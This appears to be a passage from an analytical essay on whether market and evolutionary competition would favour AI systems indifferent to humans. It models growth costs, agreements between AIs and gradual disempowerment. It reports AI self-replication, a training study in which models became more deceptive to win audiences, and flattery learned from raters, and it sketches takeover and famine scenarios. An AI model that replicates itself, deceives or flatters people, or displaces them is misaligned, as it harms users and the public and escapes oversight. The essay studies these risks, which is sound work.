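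Müller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports them. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 failures a day across a hundred million daily conversations. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always had to judge animals by outward traits. But a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so it can harm far more people than a badly bred dog can.

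Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and broke into other machines to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry mainly argues that people confuse two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has lasting drives because they helped its ancestors survive, while a program has a narrow target that somebody gave it. A moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the deception works, but a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone and does nothing without a request to answer. One reader objected that AI agents already pursue goals, and that the time they can spend doing so doubles about every seven months. These agents still get their goals from people, so the objection doesn't show that they have evolved drives, but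 it does suggest that the picture of an AI waiting passively for questions is out of date.

Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. A regulator would need to know which systems such a ban covered. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore ask for a measurable threshold of an AI system's ability to evolve, above which controls should apply.

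### The model that Cowen asked for

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 per cent based on verbal arguments, although economics and evolutionary biology are full of models he could have used. Cowen wanted a model to include the simple facts that people will spread the AIs that please them and that most people don't look for ruthless assistants. People can also set terms for AIs, as they do for employees, and stop investing in those that shirk.

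The complaint is fair, because the Price equation says nothing about why one design outsells another. A small model of the buyer's decision helps. Suppose a company would gain b a year from an agent that sometimes breaks the law. The chance of getting caught is q, getting caught costs the company F, and outsiders lose H either way. If the company counts each dollar that outsiders lose as k dollars of its own, it prefers the lax agent when

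b > qF + kH

Suppose b is $10,000, F is $100,000, q is 5 per cent and H is $1 million. A company that cares nothing for outsiders has a k of zero. Its expected loss from getting caught is $5,000, so it chooses the lax agent and expects to come out $5,000 ahead, while other people lose $1 million. It would choose the strict agent if the chance of getting caught rose above 10 per cent, or if it valued a dollar of other people's losses at more than half a cent.

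Cowen's first point therefore matters a great deal, since even slight scruples can change what a buyer chooses. But a company with scruples gives up $5,000 a year that a rival without them keeps. If that money helps the rival grow, selection among companies will slowly undo some of the good that scruples do. Well-written contracts, his second point, help employers more than outsiders, because they make an agent serve its employer better, and the employer may want things that are bad for everyone else.

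### Training for sales, votes and clicks

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what language models learn when they have to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions of a message about it. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers, voters or readers, each with a different personal background, who chose between the versions. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for false or harmful content.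 Its verdicts matched human checkers' verdicts in 88 of 100 sampled cases.

In their summary at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, El and Zou reported that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. Disinformation rose by 22.3 per cent alongside a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, and by 188.6 per cent alongside a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

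The effects are smaller than these figures suggest. The "sales" were choices by simulated customers, and 6.3 per cent means that the trained Llama model won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the untrained version, where a tie would be 50. The 14.0 per cent increase in deception is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that gained 6.3 points in sales increased deception by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures pair one model's vote figure with the other model's disinformation figure.

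The table uses text feedback throughout, so each row compares like with like.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won (points) | False or misleading messages before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
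| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |

The most worrying result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. But Llama gained readers while becoming more accurate, so a model could win without adding falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better. The trained models also won more often with a second simulated audience, defined only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but disinformation in the election messages stayed level on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

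El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its success rate with simulated customers. The extra appeal therefore extended to real people, but this test didn't measure how much of it came from deception.

Deception can go undetected in such a market because the simulated customers saw only the pitches. In one pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the original description didn't mention silicone, and the customers couldn't check the claim. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou accept that real users might reduce the problem by penalising false claims in this way.

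The experiment also limits what Boudry's point about deception can prove. He is right that a language model gains no offspring by lying, and the benefit of misleading a customer went to the seller. But a false pitch that won became part of the model's training, so successful deception did shape its later behaviour.

### What buyers reward

When a shop buys an AI sales agent, the shopper has no part in the purchase. This distinction between buyers and outsiders explains much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics. Rinehart's argument that competition improves alignment is most convincing where a fault hurts the company paying for the model, as when a coding agent deletes the company's files.

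Buyers are worse at judging faults they can't see. Hendrycks points out that people who rate a model's answers reward it for saying what they believe rather than what is true. A model may therefore learn to flatter. Someone who shows two models a weak business plan may well prefer the one that praises it, and when the business fails, they may have no way to connect the failure with the praise. Competition for customers could make models flatter more, even though flattery harms those customers.

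Buyers consider harm to strangers only because of the law, their reputation or their conscience. Conscience may have some effect, but few Ford buyers paid extra for seat belts even to protect themselves, so companies probably won't voluntarily spend much to protect people they will never meet. Developers sometimes do protect strangers, as Moonshot and Anthropic have, but competition limits how much they can spend on it.

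Markets will probably favour AI systems that treat their users well in ways the users can see, and that disregard other people wherever doing so is profitable and goes unpunished. Such systems would be harmful enough to justify liability and regulation, but much less dangerous than the power-seeking AIs that Hendrycks expects.

Even the market might not select against slight caring about human survival because, as Christiano argued about training, it would hardly interfere with anything else. Suppose designs that care slightly spread more slowly than others by one part in a billion per generation. After a million generations, the ratio of caring to uncaring designs would have fallen by only 0.1 per cent. If caring slowed them by 1 per cent instead, the ratio would fall to about 1/23,000 of its original value within a thousand generations.

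## How a small cost grows when AI systems compete with one another

A cost of 1 per cent a year would matter little to an AI with no rivals. But if several AIs hold resources and reinvest what they earn, those that pay to keep people alive grow more slowly than the rest, and the gap can widen every year.

### Yearly costs and single delays

Suppose some AIs, the payers, spend part of their resources on people and the others spend nothing. The others' holdings grow at a rate g a year. The payers' holdings grow at g − c, where c is the yearly cost of keeping people alive as a fraction of what the payers own. Dividing one group's holdings by the other's cancels g. If the payers hold a share x of everything, then after t years

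x / (1 − x) = [x₀ / (1 − x₀)] × e^(−ct)

where x₀ is the share they started with. The left-hand side is the payers' odds, or what they own for each unit that the others own.

If the two groups start level and c is 1 per cent, the odds fall from 1 to 0.37 in a century, which leaves the systems that keep humans alive with 27 per cent of the total. After 500 years they hold 0.7 per cent. The table shows their share for other values of c.

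| Cost to the payers each year | After 10 years (%) | After 100 years (%) | After 500 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 49.8 | 47.5 | 37.8 |
| 1 per cent | 47.5 | 26.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 per cent | 26.9 | 0.005 | effectively 0 |

The effect of a cost depends only on its yearly size multiplied by how many years it lasts. A cost of a billionth a year would take a billion years to have the same effect as a cost of 1 per cent a year has in a century.

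If AI systems stop growing for a month to keep humans alive, they end up about 6 per cent smaller than they would have been in an economy that doubles every year, and half the size in one that doubles every month. If they and their competitors started out equal in size, their share of the total falls to 48.6 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second. It then stays there, because both groups grow at the same rate again. Losing half one's size to a single delay is as bad as losing 1 per cent a year for 69 years.

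### Whether the cost keeps pace with growth

The formula assumes that c stays the same for ever, so that an AI with a thousand times the resources spends a thousand times as much on people. Eight billion people don't need a thousand times as much food because an AI has become richer. If the cost is a fixed amount, c shrinks as the payers grow, and the odds never fall below

[x₀ / (1 − x₀)] × (1 − c₀/g)

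where c₀ is the cost at the start, as a fraction of what the payers then own, and is smaller than g. With c₀ at 1 per cent and an economy that doubles every year, payers who start level with their rivals still hold 49.6 per cent in the end. With growth of 3 per cent a year they keep 40 per cent. Faster growth therefore makes a fixed cost easier to bear, although it makes a delay more expensive.

Some costs do grow as fast as the economy. While AIs are confined to the Earth, land becomes more valuable as their economy grows. If land earns a tenth of all income, and people's fields are a tenth of the useful land, AIs that leave those fields alone give up 1 per cent of the economy's income every year, however large the economy becomes. The cost of human oversight might also grow this fast if people had to approve a fixed fraction of an AI's decisions.

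Even if keeping humans alive slows an AI system's growth, the effect has limited time to build up, because growth runs out of room. Suppose the systems that keep humans alive start with a 50 per cent share and grow 1 per cent more slowly as a result, so that the ratio of their size to their rivals' is multiplied by 2^(−0.01) each time the rivals double. Starting from the power people use today, an economy can double its energy use only about 44 times before it needs the whole output of the Sun. By then, the slower-growing systems' share would have fallen to 42 per cent. Another 70 doublings would take in all the 10²¹ or so stars within reach, and those systems would still have 31 per cent.

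### Which investors survive

Competition could continue after growth ends, because owners can go on buying one another's property. Economists have studied this process among investors. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, traces the idea to the 1950s, when Milton Friedman and others argued that firms which happened to maximise profits would prosper and the rest would lose their capital. For a long time, few people checked this argument with a formal model.

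The model in Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) has traders who live for ever and share a limited supply of goods. In each period a trader consumes part of its wealth and invests the rest in securities that pay out if a particular event happens. A trader's discount factor, β, says how much it values consumption in the next period compared with the same consumption now. In a simple version, where satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, each trader saves exactly the fraction β of its wealth. If two traders agree about the odds of every event, the ratio of their wealth after t periods is

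(β₁ / β₂)^t

times what it was at the start. Suppose one saves 98 per cent of its wealth each year and the other 99 per cent. After a century the first trader's share has dropped from half to 27 per cent, the same result as before, although the economy hasn't grown at all. The patient trader has gradually bought the other's claims on the future.

Traders can also lose by misjudging the odds. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index:

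s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each event, q is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum measures how wrong the trader is. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing. An investor who bets as if a fair coin lands heads 57 per cent of the time falls behind about as fast as one who spends an extra 1 per cent of its wealth each year. An AI that supported people could therefore keep up with indifferent rivals if it forecast a little better than they did.

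The model also treats all kinds of spending alike. An AI that spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on feeding people loses ground no faster than one that spends 1 per cent on making paperclips it will never sell. Both fall behind an AI that reinvests everything, because they spend early, and an indifferent AI may be as keen to enjoy its paperclips early as a kind one is to feed people.

But this result depends on total resources being limited, and preferences matter more in a growing economy. If a trader's satisfaction from consuming an amount z is z^δ/δ, with δ below 1, and total resources grow at a rate G, the index becomes s + δG. A δ close to 1 means that each extra unit is worth nearly as much as the last, and a δ of 0 corresponds to logarithmic preferences. In an economy growing at 5 per cent a year, a trader with s = −0.01 and logarithmic preferences has an index of −0.01. A much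 less patient trader, with s = −0.05 and δ = 0.9, has a higher index of −0.05 + 0.045 = −0.005 and ends up owning nearly everything.

This weakens the hope that AIs will have logarithmic preferences. An AI with those preferences always gives people some share of its resources, while one that values every extra star as much as the last may give them nothing, and growth favours the second kind. It is less of a threat to the capped wish, in which an AI wants people to stay alive but gains nothing from giving them more, because an AI can have that wish and still want stars as much as any of its rivals.

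The theory has other gaps. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that markets may fail to favour traders with accurate beliefs if people cannot trade claims on every possible event. Over-optimistic investors may then save more than sensible ones and drive them out. AIs would surely face some risks that nobody could insure, such as a war that destroyed the insurer. The 2008 survey also cites Dutta and Radner, who found that firms maximising their expected dividends will almost certainly fail at some point, while firms with other policies have a chance of lasting for ever.

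Selection among investors may also take a very long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) describes it as "excessively slow" when investors differ only in how accurate their beliefs are. It also finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. An AI economy might fit centuries of ordinary growth into a few years, so the slowness of selection on a human timescale is only limited reassurance. But the theory doesn't support the claim that competition must eliminate every AI that cares about people.

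### Spreading first and spending later

If spending early would lose the race, a caring AI could wait and spend later. Carl Shulman, who worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on their racing model, made this argument in 2012. He imagined two civilisations expanding into empty space. One wants to fill the universe with people leading happy lives, and the other, which he called the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the first could spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts if it waited to create happy lives until it had reached the most distant galaxies it could.

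Each civilisation would spread by sending out probes that build copies of themselves at every stop. A probe already needs an enormous store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to look after people's welfare later might add a billionth to its data. The data is a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, a distance light covers in less than four days.

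In an infinite universe even that would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before the difference matters. Shulman also expected the instruction to survive the journey. Living things pick up errors when they reproduce, but a computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that have changed.

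Robin Hanson agreed with much of this in a comment, provided the civilisation could be patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else at first. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. A third pointed out that the plan also depends on being able to defend the galaxies afterwards, since an owner who has to put everything into weapons has nothing left for welfare.

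In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against locust-like ones, even after people had solved the technical problem of alignment. One commenter guessed that taking no precautions against locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but thought much more would be at risk if attackers in space had the advantage over defenders.

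Shulman's argument works well for its intended purpose, the welfare of people who might live in the distant future, but not for the eight billion people alive today, who need food while the expansion is still under way. An AI that expanded at full speed, intending to be kind later, would overheat the Earth just as an indifferent one would.

A caring AI could still move people into shelters quickly, feed them, and postpone everything beyond bare survival until the expansion was over. Building the shelters would delay the AI once, and running them would take a fixed amount of resources, so neither would keep reducing its share. This prospect is much better than the table of yearly costs suggests. The most dangerous period is the beginning, when shelters don't yet exist, people still need farmland and a breathable atmosphere, and the AIs have little else to compete for.

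### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano gave a more general reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an unaligned AI could use a strategy to gain influence over the distant future, people with similar resources could use it too and gain about as much. Under this assumption, if people with aligned AIs started with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they would end up with roughly 90 per cent of the influence, because they could copy any plan that worked for the other side.

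The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a method that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

To copy a superintelligence's plans, people would need AIs that were both capable and aligned. A critic in the discussion that followed thought these requirements might conflict, because an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that makes its owner money and ensures that the owner stays in control of it, rather than one that obeys an instruction like "start a car company". The discussion also covered the simpler risk that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good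 idea at the time.

Christiano accepted that unaligned AIs might begin with an advantage if they cared more about the distant future than people do. He considered this a one-time loss that wouldn't change the competition afterwards. That seems right for money and influence, which people can invest just as well as an AI can.

It is much less convincing for human survival, because people can't copy some plans. A machine can keep working after it releases a plague or lets its factories poison the air, but people who did the same would die. A rival could also threaten to do these things unless it was given more resources. An indifferent AI would ignore a threat to people, so there would be no point in making one. An AI that cared about people might give in, and the more it cared, the more resources it could lose, even if feeding them took almost none.

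### War between AIs

Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the greatest danger to people after a takeover, because an AI fighting for its existence may need every advantage it can get, including the land and energy that people depend on.

A simple formula shows how war changes the price of a delay. Suppose one AI has strength A, its rival has strength B, and the first wins with probability

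A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where m measures how decisive strength is. When m is 1, an AI with half its rival's strength still wins a third of the time. When m is 10, it wins about one time in a thousand.

| A month's delay, from a level start | Chance of winning if m = 1 (%) | Chance of winning if m = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry doubles every year | 48.6 | 36 |
| Industry doubles every month | 33 | 0.1 |

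If growth is fast and wars are decisive, an AI that spends a month sparing people would almost certainly not survive. Caring slightly about people couldn't justify that. If growth is slow, or weapons favour the defender, spending the same month would put the AI at only a modest disadvantage.

An AI that spares people also has to worry about what its rivals do to them, because everyone on Earth shares one atmosphere. Redwood Research points out that if even some AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. If nine AIs each gave up a month to spare humanity but a tenth boiled the oceans, the nine would have achieved nothing. The danger of deliberate killing also grows with the number of rogue AIs, since a larger group is more likely to include one that would gain from something like a pandemic.

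### When AIs could agree to share the cost

If every AI stopped for the same month, none would fall behind the others. Each would lose only the galaxies that moved out of reach during that month, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. An agreement to stop together would therefore spare each AI the ruinous loss it would suffer by stopping alone.

Indifferent AIs would have no reason of their own to sign, but those that cared could pay them. If the caring AIs held a share x of all resources, compensating everyone else for a loss of d would take a fraction

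d(1 − x) / x

of what the caring AIs owned. With only 1 per cent of all resources, they could buy a month's delay for about 1.5 billionths of their holdings. The price depends heavily on patience. If the other AIs valued next year's resources 10 per cent less than this year's, each would want nearly 1 per cent of its wealth for waiting a month, and the caring AIs would have to hand over about 87 per cent of everything they had.

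A signatory could also cheat. Suppose all the AIs have promised to stop building, and one secretly carries on for a week before the others notice. If its industry doubles every year, it gains a little over 1 per cent on them, which they could probably tolerate. If its industry doubles every month, it gains 18 per cent. An agreement therefore depends on inspections, and these must detect cheating sooner when industry grows faster.

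AIs might be better than governments at enforcing agreements. They could let one another examine their code, or jointly build a new system to enforce the terms, although each would still have to verify that its rival was running the code it had shown. Simple rules would help, because inspectors could check a ban on heavy industry anywhere on Earth far more easily than a limit on each AI's share of the planet's waste heat. The signatories would also have to keep policing newcomers, since anyone outside the agreement could outgrow them.

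Timing is the main obstacle to an agreement between AIs. They would find it easiest to agree when there were few of them, growth was slow and none expected to win outright. But people would be in most danger when growth was fast and power was shifting from month to month. Each AI might then delay agreeing because it expected to be in a better position to bargain or fight in a few weeks. An agreement might also leave people out. Indifferent AIs could avoid a war by dividing up the Earth between them, including the farmland people depend on.

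### Losing the land without a takeover

People could also lose their food supply without a war or a takeover, if machines outbid them for land. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called the general danger "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. Once AIs do the work, that reason weakens, and AI also gives governments more influence over what people think and makes it harder for people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues warned that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan that would. They thought human extinction was a plausible result, because people need a substantial amount of the world's resources to flourish.

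Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a version of this story in detail in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended the killing. In four of their five categories, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intends it, and in the fifth nobody does.

That story begins with language models handling business letters and robots doing the laundry. People make friends with their robots, and some countries give the robots legal rights. AIs advise politicians and later run for office. Unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who made them. They soon do nearly all the work and most of the buying, and they outnumber human voters. In one region after another, solar panels and other machinery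 become more profitable than crops. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. The machines kill the few who turn violent, and most of the others starve within a few years.

Rising land rents can be enough to make food unaffordable for most people. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, and an AI company offers $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A farmer can match the offer only by charging each of the ten an extra $2,000 a year for food. If the company's offer doubles every year, the extra charge reaches $64,000 per person after five years. People who own shares in the AI companies may be able to pay that, but everyone else has to rely on somebody's help, even though every land deal was voluntary and profitable for the landowner.

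The rest of Critch and Tsimerman's story depends on political choices, above all the decision to give robots the vote. Salib and Goldstein hoped that the right to own property and make contracts would give AIs a reason to live in peace with people. In the story, such rights help machines displace people. Both could be true, because a right to trade is useful until people have nothing left to sell but the land that feeds them, and then it becomes dangerous.

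### Whether owners and voters would step in

The obvious objection is that people would notice a famine coming, because food prices would rise for years beforehand. If AIs are aligned, both the owners of AI companies and voters will have excellent advisers who can tell them where things are heading. Voters could tax the companies, protect farmland or change the government, and the courts could deal with any company whose AIs had stopped serving their owners.

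*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a narrower version of this objection. It accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence when nobody needs their work, and that power could end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. But it finds little reason to think those people would lose power too, unless their AIs were misaligned.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people aren't the only ones who would get AI. For the sake of argument, it gives individuals 60 per cent of the world's power to act, and companies and states 20 per cent each. If AI made all three ten times as effective, those shares wouldn't change. But suppose it made individuals ten times as effective and companies and states twenty times, because they can afford more computing and can reorganise themselves around AI. Individuals' share would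 drop to 43 per cent, even though each of them had a loyal and capable assistant.

Good advice also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. An honest AI might tell its owner that it could build a more profitable successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner whose rivals were accepting such offers might accept too. The chance that every successor was aligned would be 59 per cent after five successors and 35 per cent after ten. Even the president could eventually lose control this way, after a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

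For a similar reason, ownership is a weaker defence than it sounds. People could try to keep their share of a changing economy by investing in every listed company, but the fastest growth might be in new companies that don't sell shares to the public. Taxes would avoid that problem for as long as the government collecting them answered to its citizens.

The objection is still strong against the claim that this route leads to extinction. As long as some people remain in charge, at least those people will eat, and feeding everyone else would take a shrinking share of what they controlled. If a country spends a tenth of its output on people who no longer work, and its output then doubles seven times, it can give them the same standard of living for less than a thousandth of its output. Even rulers with very little sympathy for their citizens might spend that much. The reply is much stronger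 against the idea that most people would keep any say in the matter.

Countries also compete, and one that turned all its farmland over to machines might grow faster for a while. Land is the one expense that wouldn't shrink as the economy grew, so the surest protection would be to keep some of it off the market. New York already does this with Central Park, which would earn far more as offices. The city can keep the park because the people who want it still control the city.
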